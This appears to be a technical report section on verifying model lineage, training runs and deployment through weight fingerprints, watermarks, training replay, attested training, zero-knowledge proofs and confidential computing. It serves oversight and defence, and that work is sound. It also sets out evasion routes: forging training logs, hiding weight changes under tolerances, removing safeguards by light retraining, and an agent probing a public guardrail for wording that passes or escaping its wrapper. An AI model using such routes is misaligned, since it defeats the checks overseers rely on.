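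Comparing weights can usually show whether one model came from another. On a scale where identical weights score 1, modelDNA scored a copy of Mistral-7B quantised to 4 bits at 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Other fingerprints also remain fairly similar after quantisation, according to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), though they vary more after pruning, which removes weights or whole parts of the model. However, modelDNA can't distinguish a plain 4-bit copy from one that has also been lightly retrained, so an approved model and a version retrained to remove its safeguards could get the same result.

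Sharif (2026) proposes a signed record for this case in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, an individual internet draft that expires on 2 October 2026. The record would include the hashes of both versions, identify the conversion tool and give the size of the errors in each layer. A verifier could reject a copy with unusually large errors, but without the original weights it would have to trust the error figures supplied by whoever made the copy.

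### A merge of two models

Developers can combine models by averaging their weights, which gives the resulting model two or more parents. A yes-or-no test could correctly link it to any of them, so it is more useful to ask how much came from each.

If model M is a merge of models A and B, with M = 0.6A + 0.4B for every weight, the same equation holds for any sample of the weights, and a tester can solve it for the proportions. Bin Adil and Aamir did this for a merge of three models whose author had published the proportions as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. They recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but their tool did not certify the model as a merge, partly because two of the parents were very similar. The tester also has to know which parents to consider. When Bin Adil and Aamir left a model's true parent off the list, the tool assigned large shares to more distant ancestors.

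Merges also complicate compute thresholds. Suppose A and B each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, and a regulator adds the two figures. The sum, 1.2 × 10^25, is above the EU's threshold. But if A and B share a base model that took 5.8 × 10^24 of those operations, the real total is only 6.2 × 10^24. The regulator would need the family tree to avoid counting the base twice.

### A distilled model

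In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher". The student has its own weights, so comparing weights can't link the two, and Zhu and colleagues define such a pair as independent. Training the student would still breach a contract that forbids training on the teacher's answers.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, use comparison models to test whether a suspect model was distilled from a teacher. They trained 50 small models on the teacher's written reasoning and 50 on reference answers to the same questions, then measured how well each predicted the teacher's reasoning. A single question barely separated the two groups, but their scores over 500 questions did not overlap. The test identified every distilled suspect, with an estimated false-positive rate of 2%, which is about the lowest rate 50 comparison models can establish.

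Chen and Du knew how the suspect models were trained and which questions their developers had asked the teacher model, but a real investigator may know neither. Anthropic, for example, would have had to pick the relevant questions out of the millions of exchanges it traced to fraudulent accounts. Training 100 comparison models as large as a leading developer's would also be very expensive.

The teacher's owner can prepare by watermarking the teacher's answers, which means making the model slightly prefer some words according to a secret pattern. In *TextSeal* (2026), students trained on watermarked solutions to maths problems picked up enough of this preference for a test to detect it. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports a similar result for a watermark that is built into the weights and would still be there if someone stole them. The watermark passed to a student trained on 40,000 generated texts.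 Students of an unmarked teacher triggered false alarms slightly more often than the intended 1%, so an investigator should include such students as controls.

### Stolen weights that the thief has signed

Suppose a thief copies the licensor's weights, signs them through Sigstore and sells them to the Singapore company, claiming to have made the model. The signature is valid, the hashes match and the log correctly records the thief's account, even though the claim is false.

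If the licensor had already logged the same hashes, which it could do without publishing the weights, a search would find the earlier entry. But changing a single weight gives the thief's file a new hash, so the search would find nothing. The licensor would then have to compare the weights to show that the two models are related, and use its log entry to show that it had its model first. If the licensor had logged nothing, the thief's entry would be older than any the licensor made later.

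The training order could also identify the real developer, since a thief is unlikely to know it. But a thief could invent an order by sorting texts by the probability the stolen model assigns them, and that order would pass the test. To prevent this, the licensor could log a commitment to the real order before giving anyone else access to the model. A thief might also disguise the weights, and Bin Adil and Aamir warn that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had considered robust.

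### What a regulator can find out

| Question | Method | What the examiner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Are these files an approved release? | Hashes and a signature | The files and a list of approved releases |
| Did the provider leave earlier weights out of its compute total? | Comparison of weights | Both models' weights |
| Does an online service use a particular open model? | Comparison of answers | Access to the service, plus control models or the training order |
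| Did a developer train on another model's answers? | Comparison models or a watermark | Logs of the questions, or a watermark added in advance |

The check on approved releases is the easiest to put into practice. A regulator could publish the hashes, and the data centre could compare them with the customer's files before loading the model. Showing that the approved model is the one answering users requires evidence from the running machine.

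Approval should not pass automatically from a model to its descendants. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. A descent test would correctly link the altered model to its approved parent but would not show that the safeguards were gone.

None of these methods can establish that the training was lawful. Sharif's proposed record of training data includes a field that reads "all_licensed: true", but a court would still have to examine the data and the licences. A descent test could show that the Singapore company built on the licensor's model, but only the contract could show whether the company had permission.

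## Proving how a model was trained

Comparing weights can show that the Singapore company's finished model descends from the licensed one, but not what the company did during the sixty days in between. The company says it trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens to make a customer-service assistant. The finished model would still pass this test if the company had trained it for twice as long or added a collection of working malware to the training data.

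### Compute, data and procedure

A regulator might want proof of how much compute a training run used, what data went into it or what procedure the company followed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives examples of each: the total number of operations, whether the training text contains code for exploiting software flaws, and the share of steps that used reinforcement learning. A rule can also combine them, for example by capping the test scores of any model trained with more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on code.

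Proving that data was included in training is easier than proving that it was left out. If a regulator requires a set of safety examples, the company can reveal those examples and prove that it trained on them. To prove that it did not train on malware, the company has to account for every record, because any unexamined batch could contain some.

The company also wants to keep its weights, data and training settings secret, so a good proof would let the regulator check what it needs to and reveal little else. The proof must also withstand costly attempts to fake it, since Shavit assumes that a developer who wants to break a rule might spend more on faking the evidence than it spent on the training run.

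### Replaying part of a run

The regulator could repeat the whole run, but at $2 per chip-hour this would cost about $11.5 million. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed repeating only parts of a run. They wanted developers to be able to prove that they had trained a model, for instance in a dispute over who owned it.

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights. Each saved copy is a *checkpoint*. The developer also records the settings, which data it used at each step, and hashes of that data.
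2. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. For each pair, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, checks the data against the hashes and repeats the training steps in between.
4. The verifier measures how far the result is from the later checkpoint, and accepts it if the distance is within a set tolerance.

Suppose the company processes 10 million tokens per step, which makes 1.4 million steps, and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The run then has 1,400 segments, and the saved weights alone take up 280 terabytes. Replaying one segment takes about 4,100 chip-hours and costs about $8,200.

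The verifier also has to know where the first checkpoint came from. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, log them accurately and claim that the stolen weights were randomly initialized. Jia and colleagues therefore require starting weights that pass a statistical test for randomness, or a separate proof of training for the model they came from. In the company's case, the licensor would have to supply that proof, which would also show how much compute had already been used to train the licensed weights.

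Shavit adapted the method for regulators. The developer keeps a *training transcript* containing the settings, the data in order and the checkpoints. At random moments, firmware on the chips saves hashes of the weights in their memory, and the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. If the developer committed to its settings and data order at the start, it can't later invent a different history to fit the hashes. It might still report one long run as several short ones to keep each under a threshold. Shavit would prevent this by making every run start from weights generated from a short, known random seed. Runs that start from a licensed model, like the company's, would need an exception.

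Committing to the data in advance doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training data as it trains. Shavit left this problem open.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added a check on the data itself. A model tends to overfit temporarily to text it was just trained on, so a verifier can test a checkpoint for whether a particular text was in the recent training data. This could expose a transcript that lists harmless text the model was never trained on. It is less useful for finding malware that the transcript leaves out, because the verifier needs a copy of the text to test for it.

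Later researchers found ways to forge logs that passed early versions of proof-of-learning for less than the cost of honest training.

### Rounding errors and tolerances

An honest replay rarely reproduces a checkpoint exactly, because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the chip model, the software and which part of the chip finishes first. *OVIG* (2026), a replay scheme in which a committee repeats parts of the run, has to allow for such differences even when everyone is honest.

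Each step of a repeated training run starts from the slightly different weights that the last step produced, so the differences grow. Jia and colleagues measured this on a small image classifier, expressing the error between the original and repeated weights as a share of the distance between two independently trained models. The error was about 0.1% when they repeated a single step and about 96% when they repeated the entire run with the same starting weights and data order. Software settings that remove some of the randomness lowered the full-run error to 57%, but they slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point.

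Replaying short segments keeps the error small, but the verifier must still allow some error, and any false result within that tolerance will pass. Each replay also starts from the company's own checkpoint, so small deviations can add up in the model without the verifier measuring the total. The company could alter the weights by less than the tolerance in each of the 1,400 segments, and every replay would still pass.

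Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, describe a method that needs no tolerance. The trainer calculates with more digits than it needs and rounds the intermediate results, which removes most of the tiny differences between machines. If a number is so close to a rounding boundary that two machines might round it differently, the trainer records which way it rounded and the verifier rounds the same way. This gave identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU. The largest model they tested had 117 million parameters, and the company's model is about 850 times larger.

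### How many segments to check

Jia and colleagues replay the segments in which the weights changed most. In *SciCheck* by Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), the verifier instead picks segments at random after the trainer has committed to its checkpoints, so the trainer can't know in advance which segments will be checked. If a fraction s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching a fabricated segment is at least 1 − (1 − s)^k.

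Suppose the company fabricated 5% of its segments. Ten checks would catch it 40% of the time, and ninety checks, which would cost about $740,000, would catch it 99% of the time. But if the company hid malware in only one of the 1,400 segments, ninety checks would find it about 6% of the time. One segment contains 10 billion tokens, enough to hold a lot of malware. Random replay is therefore much better at exposing a largely invented run than at proving that the company kept something out of the training data.

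Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect cheating from statistics about each training step, without replaying any steps. This caught some kinds of tampering, but fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics looked no more suspicious than honest ones. Their full method rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs and cost 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier trains its own reference model. The method was affordable for their models, which had at most 500,000 parameters, but would cost $17–26 million for the company's.

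Replay also exposes the checkpoints and data to whoever runs it. Shavit suggests replaying the training on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The company would first hand over hashes of its transcript, then load the real files inside the cluster, which would report only whether the checks passed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version that replays selected steps for selected layers inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), though it still needs a tolerance.

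### Attested training

If the company did all its training in a TEE, the hardware could produce evidence during the run, and nobody would have to repeat the run. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to do this for language models. They call the method *property attestation* because the signed report supports a claim about a model or dataset, such as "this data produced this model", as well as identifying the software on the machine.

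Training data is usually too large for the protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk, where the machine's operator could alter a record after the system had hashed the dataset but before training used it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as training reads it. Training reads records in random order, so the system needs a combined hash that doesn't depend on the order. It turns each record into a large number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping the remainder after division by a 2,048-bit prime. The result is the same in any order, but it changes if a record is altered. PAL\*M also includes each record's position in its hash, so the operator can't secretly swap two records.

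The rest is ordinary remote attestation, except that the evidence also covers the training. The protected software hashes the settings, the model's design and the tokenizer. It then trains the model on a GPU that has supplied signed evidence of its configuration, and hashes the finished model. Finally, the processor's attestation system signs one report covering the software, the requester's challenge and the hashes of all inputs and outputs.

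Because everything is in one report, the company can't combine the data hash from one run with the model hash from another. A report on further training also includes the hash of the starting model, so the regulator could check whether the company began with the licensed weights.

The regulator sees hashes, which can show that the data matches a known dataset but not what an unknown dataset contains. The company could run a second attested program that counts the tokens or searches every record for known malware, and reports only the result. Searching every record gives better evidence that something was left out of the data than replaying a sample does, though the search would still miss unknown malware.

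Chantasantitam and colleagues tested PAL\*M on an Intel server processor and a single Nvidia H100, and reported an overhead of under 11% for common operations. Training GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, had an overhead of 5.61% with the data on disk and almost none when the data fitted in protected memory. But the overhead slightly exceeded 11% for two of the common operations, which were testing an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice questions and running a 50-prompt chat with the same model.

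These figures are the added time divided by the total running time, so they understate the slowdown. Calculating statistics for a large collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332, which is 74% longer, but the reported overhead is 42.5%. The comparison runs also used the Intel TEE, so the figures exclude any overhead from the TEE itself.

Hashing probably wouldn't stop PAL\*M from working at the company's scale. Each record of 1,024 tokens took about 2.4 milliseconds to hash. If the company's 4,000 chips were in 500 servers, each server would spend about 19 hours of one processor core's time hashing over the sixty days. Combining reports from 500 servers would be harder, since some servers might be faulty or send falsified reports. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave that problem to future work. Newer hardware helps within a server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance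 on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that also encrypt the links between GPUs.

PAL\*M's threat model is more worrying. It assumes that an attacker controls the host machine's software, disk and network, but that the Intel and Nvidia hardware works correctly. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a formal verification tool to confirm that the protocol is secure under those assumptions. They leave defences against side channels (leaks through signals such as timing) to other work, and they exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections or swapping the GPU. But a data centre's owner has months of physical access to its machines. Shavit, writing about governments as possible cheaters, assumes that unlimited physical access is enough to defeat a chip's attestation, and proposes that inspectors look for signs of tampering. Without such inspections, PAL\*M's evidence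 is much more trustworthy when the possible cheater is a customer renting the chips than when it is their owner.

Older GPUs have no TEE. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses a separate protected processor to control the run on these GPUs and recompute a random sample of their work. This method is again subject to the limits of sampling, but it could extend attestation to chips already in data centres.

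### Zero-knowledge proof of training

A zero-knowledge proof could show how a model was trained without revealing the data or relying on trust in a chip maker, but proving every operation in a training run has been far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image model. At that rate, proving the company's 1.4 million steps would take about 40 years, even if each step were as small as VGG-11's.

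Liang and colleagues offer a way to prove how well a finished model performs on a test, which is easier than proving how it was trained. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the committed model does on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. This method could support a rule about test scores, but it doesn't show what data or how much compute produced the model.

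In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a regulator could check the training itself by sampling it. Their design uses Merkle trees. To build one, a computer hashes each item in a dataset, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. The root commits the owner to the entire dataset, but the owner can later prove that one record belongs to it without revealing the others.

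1. Before training, the company publishes a commitment to its training specification, its dataset and its starting weights. The specification describes a complete training step and stays private.
2. The auditor picks random records, and the company proves that it carried out one full training step on them as specified.
3. During training, the company's GPUs publish hashes of intermediate results at every step. Each step's entry is linked to the one before.
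4. A device on the cables between servers hashes the traffic. Ideally the auditor owns it. A network card with signed firmware would be easier to install but less secure.
5. Once the record is fixed, the auditor picks a step and some numbers within it. The company recalculates that part and proves that the numbers follow from the specification and match both sets of hashes.

Without the network device, all the evidence would come from the company, which could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. The device also limits what the company can hide about a declared run, because the traffic has to match what it declared.

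**Real low-precision arithmetic.** Earlier zero-knowledge systems converted a model's numbers to a fixed-point format, so they proved a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs had done. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the GPUs' actual calculation, including its rounding. GPUs often multiply 16-bit numbers and add the results in 32 bits. The proof would break each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and check that the chip had multiplied, added and rounded correctly. The company would also have to make its GPUs add numbers in a fixed order, so that it could reproduce every value exactly and the check would not need to allow for small differences.

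The auditor would check 4,605 random entries in each selected table of results. If 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be about 10^−20, but if only one in 10,000 were wrong, the chance would be 63%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the hashes and the network device provide further protection, but concede that they have no formal analysis of how small a harmful change could be.

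**Compute limits.** The proof of each step could add that step's operations to a running total and confirm that the total was under 10^25. To get around this, the company would have to train a larger model, use more data or run more steps than it declared. A larger model would not fit the committed weights, and extra steps would create extra network traffic. If the company trained on twice the declared data, half its steps would use records outside the committed dataset, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of those steps. The total would need to start at 3 × 10^24 to count the operations used to train the licensed weights, and confirming that figure would require evidence from the licensor.

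### Estimated cost and open problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the changes to training would cost $2–10 million for a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and a $100 million training budget. A broad mix of checks would add about $326,000, while checks on compute alone would cost $15,000–25,000. Proving one complete step would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months.

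Most of these figures are estimates. The largest overhead comes from making the GPUs repeat their calculations exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2%, depending on the length of the text, for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Developers of the largest models often also split each layer between GPUs. Existing ways of making this repeatable lose 64–89% of the bandwidth for combining the GPUs' results, so the total overhead could be higher until someone writes better software.

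They list thirteen open problems:

1. finding a faster way than sampling to check matrix multiplication with rounded numbers;
2. reducing the cost of proving each multiplication and addition;
3. proving backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to adjust each weight, for a language model with at least a million parameters;
4. making the attention part of backpropagation repeatable with a slowdown of less than 5%;
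5. covering chips from different makers, which round and add differently;
6. building an open-hardware network device that can hash traffic at 400 gigabits a second;
7. matching the bytes on the network to the numbers in the model;
8. observing traffic between GPUs inside one server;
9. distinguishing accidental hardware errors, of which a large run may have hundreds, from cheating;
10. covering mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token;
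11. covering reinforcement learning;
12. covering runs spread over several data centres;
13. converting ordinary training code into the formal specification.

The third problem is the most serious. Nobody has produced such a proof for a full language model using the GPUs' own arithmetic, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say they would have to redesign the protocol if this can't be done. "Possible" in their title is premature because, although they have a detailed design and a plausible budget, the central step hasn't been shown to work even for a model 100,000 times smaller than the company's. The tenth and eleventh problems also matter now, because many leading models are mixtures of experts and developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning.

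### Comparing the three approaches

| | Replay | Attested training | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $8,200 per segment in the company's case, plus storage | 5.61% of running time for GPT-2, on top of the TEE's own cost | Estimated 2–10% of the training budget |
| What the verifier learns | Weights and data, unless the replay runs on protected machines | Hashes and the attested results | The proved claim, the number of layers and the model's approximate size |
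| Scale reached | Exact replay of a 117-million-parameter model | Training a 124-million-parameter model and fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter one, on one GPU | In earlier work, one step of a limited kind of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model |
| What the verifier must trust | The machine that runs the replay, and usually a tolerance | The chip makers, and that nobody has tampered with the hardware | The cryptography, the proof software and the network device |

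None of the three has been demonstrated on close to 4,000 chips, and none by itself reveals a training run the company never declared. Ansari puts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing compute, and among those an international treaty would need most.

Attested training looks like the best choice for a regulator that trusts the chip makers, because the hardware is already on sale and the system can measure every record. The regulator could also replay a few segments of the training run on its own machines. If the data centre's owner had extracted a signing key and used it to report an invented run, the replayed weights would not match the reported ones. A few replays would probably miss a single hidden batch of malware, so the regulator would still rely on the hardware for evidence that the company had left malware out of the training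 data.

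## What is running: attested execution environments

The licensor has sent the Singapore company encrypted weights and will release the key only to servers that run the agreed training program. But the company chooses what to load on those servers, and the data centre's staff control them. If the licensor relied on their word, it could not detect three attacks listed in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one processor maker's protections. An attacker could run the program without encryption while claiming to use it, change the code before loading it, or run a different program.

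A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this, and the kind that suits AI work is a *confidential virtual machine*. A virtual machine is a simulated computer. One server can run several of them under a controlling program, the hypervisor, which can normally read everything inside them. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs (such as the H100) and newer Blackwell GPUs (such as the B200) can work with either. Intel (2026) warns that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE, because it depends on the processor's TEE to establish trust in the GPU and manage its data.

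*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two benefits of such systems. *Integrity* means that the stated program produced the output, and *confidentiality* means that outsiders cannot see the data. A regulator who wants to know which program ran needs only integrity, but the licensor also needs confidentiality because a single leak would expose its weights.

### From start-up to the release of the key

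Take one of the company's servers, with an Intel processor and eight Blackwell GPUs.

1. The hypervisor loads the virtual machine's firmware, the first software it runs. Intel's TDX module, which the processor shields from the hypervisor, hashes the firmware and stores the result. The firmware measures the next layer before starting it, and the process continues up to the training program.
2. Each GPU starts its own firmware and accepts only code that Nvidia has signed. It blocks the host from reading its memory and most of its settings. The driver, the software in the virtual machine that controls the GPU, then agrees secret keys with it.
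3. The licensor sends a nonce. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys and asks the processor for a report that includes the nonce and a hash of the public key. An Intel program on the same server signs the report.
4. Each GPU signs a report of its own, which also includes a nonce.
5. Intel's verification service checks the processor's report and forwards the GPU reports to Nvidia's service, which compares their measurements with its reference values. Intel combines the results and signs them.
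6. The licensor checks the combined result against its own policy. If it is satisfied, it encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPUs. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, programs can run on the GPUs only after attestation succeeds.

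The public key in step 3 stops a dishonest host from forwarding a genuine report and collecting the licensor's key for itself. The host can intercept the message in step 6 but can't decrypt it.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces the GPU's side of this exchange on an H100. The GPU combines a secret burned into the chip with measurements of its firmware to produce the key that signs its reports. Five certificates link that key to Nvidia. The verifier uses its own copy of Nvidia's top certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks Nvidia whether any of the others have been revoked. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings.

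Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request, so the company's 4,000 chips would need 500 requests. Each result gives a single pass or fail for the group, with details for every GPU, including its model, firmware versions and whether debugging is off. Intel issues no result if Nvidia's service is down, and the nonce may expire before the check finishes if Nvidia's service is slow.

### Which links are encrypted

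| Link | Protection |
|---|---|
| Processor to main memory | Encrypted |
| Processor to GPU, including commands | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU within a Blackwell server | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU within an eight-chip Hopper server | Not encrypted |
| GPU to its own memory | Not encrypted, but the host has no access |
| Server to disk, and server to server | Encrypted only if software in the virtual machine does it |

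Data on its way to a GPU normally passes through an area of ordinary memory that the host can read. The virtual machine therefore encrypts the data first, and the GPU decrypts it and checks that nobody has altered it. Both sides also count the messages, so the host can't resend an old one.

Sources disagree about whether Nvidia GPUs encrypt their own memory. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential virtual machines across a cluster, describes Nvidia's protection as memory encryption. Gu and colleagues, who examined the H100 in much more detail, say that data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory for the chip to process it. The memory's protection comes from blocking the host's access and from placing the memory inside the chip's package, where it is hard to tap.

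The Hopper row in the table matters to the licensor because the GPUs pass parts of the model's calculations to each other. The GPU reports identify the chip model, so the licensor could refuse to release the key to Hopper servers.

### What the reports measure

A TDX report contains several measurements. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) matches them to the parts of the virtual machine as follows.

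| Field | What it covers |
|---|---|
| MRTD | The virtual machine's initial firmware |
| RTMR0 | The firmware's data and settings |
| RTMR1 | The core of the operating system, the files it needs to start, and its start-up options |
| RTMR2 | Applications and other files, if the operating system records them |
| RTMR3 | Reserved |
| Report data | 64 bytes chosen by the virtual machine, such as a hash of the nonce and public key |

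The report also identifies the TDX module and the virtual machine's security settings. The four RTMR registers accept additions but not deletions. The TDX module hashes each new measurement together with the old value, so a program that has been recorded can't remove the record while the virtual machine is running.

The "driver" measurements in Nvidia's GPU reports do not cover the driver itself, which runs on the processor. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer on Nvidia's forum who had changed the GPU driver was surprised that attestation still passed. The reply explained that the measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, along with the GPU's built-in firmware and permanent settings. A verifier who checked only the GPU report could therefore approve a genuine GPU controlled by an altered driver, which could leak the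 keys that protect traffic to the GPU. To prevent this, the licensor has to make sure that the processor's measurements cover the driver.

### Changes after launch

The company's run lasts sixty days, but most of these measurements date from its first few minutes. The "runtime measurements" in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* are hashes of firmware and settings, and don't record what the GPU later computed. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work at Nvidia, describes existing GPU attestation as static and limited to load time.

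Someone can change a virtual machine after launch by logging in to it. Many clusters use Kubernetes to start and manage programs. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine and act as its most powerful user. The administrator could then read the decrypted weights, and the launch measurements would still be correct.

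EnclaveX measures the training or inference program as it runs. A module in the operating system, which the launch report covers, hashes the program and signs the result. A separate service releases the decryption keys to that program only if the hash is on an approved list. The operating system also blocks copying of the program's memory. Schambach and colleagues found no measurable slowdown beyond that caused by the confidential virtual machine. EnclaveX is a sensible addition, and the licensor could also require an operating system that doesn't allow remote logins.

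Measuring the program won't detect an attacker who takes it over without changing its files. Malicious input can exploit a bug to make a program jump to the wrong instructions, and researchers have shown this on GPUs. To detect this, WarpGuard records the path a program takes on both the processor and the GPU and compares it with the paths the code allows. It also checks that the processor launches the right GPU program at each point, since an attacker could substitute another approved program. Lindenmeier and colleagues tested WarpGuard on a small computer designed for robots, and they assume that the operating system and GPU driver are sound. It is unknown whether WarpGuard could keep up with a large training run.

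The licensor could ask for a new report every hour. That would reveal whether the server had restarted with different software or had loaded a new program that the operating system recorded, but not whether a program had been hijacked, because all the measurements would stay the same.

### Which model is running

Neither report covers the model weights by default. A program reads them from disk after it starts, so the server's measurements stay the same whichever model it loads.

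The program can close this gap by hashing the weights as it loads them. It can stop if the hash is wrong, or add the hash to the report, as PAL\*M does with datasets and models. Training changes the weights at every step, so a program that trains a model has to hash the finished model as well.

Releasing the key gives the licensor some evidence of which model is running, since the key decrypts only the licensor's weights. But the program behind the company's assistant could still decrypt the approved model, leave it idle and answer customers with a different one. To rule this out, the verifier needs a measured program whose code uses only the weights that the program itself has hashed.

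### A safeguard that ran but may not work

Developers often say that a *guardrail*, a program that checks an AI system's requests and answers, protects their users, but a user of an online service can't see whether the guardrail is switched on. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that can show this for each answer.

The developer puts a public guardrail in a wrapper program inside a TEE. The hardware measures the wrapper, which then loads the developer's private agent and passes every request and answer through the guardrail. For each answer, the TEE signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the request and answer. The user compares the measurement with the published code and recomputes the hash, without needing to see the agent.

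Jin and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves instead of TDX, so their users have to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly. They changed a line of the guardrail (10 trials), a byte of the signed report (100 trials) or the answer (100 trials), and verification failed every time. Running in the TEE made the guardrails and the agent 25–38% slower, and signing a report took about a tenth of a second.

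This is good evidence that users can detect a missing or altered guardrail. But the guardrail for harmful content, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test, and 41% of its warnings were about safe ones. An answer can therefore come with a valid proof and still be harmful. Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can also test the agent against it until the agent finds wording that gets through. Jin and colleagues say nobody should advertise the proof as a proof of safety.

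The hardware does not measure the agent. If the wrapper has a flaw that lets the agent run commands inside the TEE, the agent could bypass the guardrail. The Llama Guard model also ran outside the TEE, as an online service. The attestation report therefore showed that the wrapper's code called the service, but not which weights produced the verdict. A regulator who required a guardrail would have to specify an acceptable error rate, test the guardrail independently and have the TEE measure the guardrail's weights.

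### The cost on one server

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai ran the same work on one server with the protections on and off. The server had eight B200 GPUs and used Intel TDX.

| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with corrected software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four or eight GPUs, with long answers | About 1.5% or 3% |
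| Inference on eight GPUs, with short answers | About 14% |
| Inference on one GPU, with standard software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs, with 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The headline performance loss for well-configured inference is 1–3%. The losses of 30–40% come mostly from software that makes the GPU wait. After producing each token, the GPU sends it to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts on the next token during the transfer, but with the protections on, standard software makes it wait for the transfer to finish. Moving the transfer to a separate worker fixes most of this. Each command sent to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer, so sending many commands in a single batch helps.

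Better software can't remove the slowdown in training, because the GPUs constantly exchange results and have to encrypt everything they send each other. At a 10–13% slowdown, the company's sixty-day run would take six to eight days longer and cost about $1.2–1.5 million more.

The inference loss depends on the length of the model's answers. It was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens. A customer-service assistant mostly gives short answers, so the company should probably budget for a loss nearer 14% than 3%.

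Confidential.ai built some of the software fixes it tested, so it has a reason to report that they work. But it also published the unflattering results, and the paired runs are a fair way to isolate the performance loss. Schambach and colleagues measured a throughput loss of 35–63% for a small model on one H200, a Hopper chip. This does not contradict the Blackwell figures, because standard software performed almost as badly on the B200. The Blackwell results exclude the time needed for attestation and for starting the virtual machine.

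### Several GPUs and many servers

Several attested GPUs can work together in one confidential virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur, writing for Nvidia in August 2025, describe modes that support eight Hopper or up to eight Blackwell GPUs. Asad and Grunseid have since trained a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s in this way. Older accounts sometimes say that attested GPUs can't work together, which was true of some systems. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s, but its confidential mode supported only one GPU at a time.

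The company's chips would be in 500 servers, each with its own virtual machine and reports. The servers would also have to check one another, or an unattested machine could join the run and receive the weights. C8s does this with a central service that verifies a combined processor and GPU report from each server, and attested servers communicate over encrypted connections. This shows how a cluster could organise the checks, but it is not evidence that training on thousands of GPUs this way would be practical.

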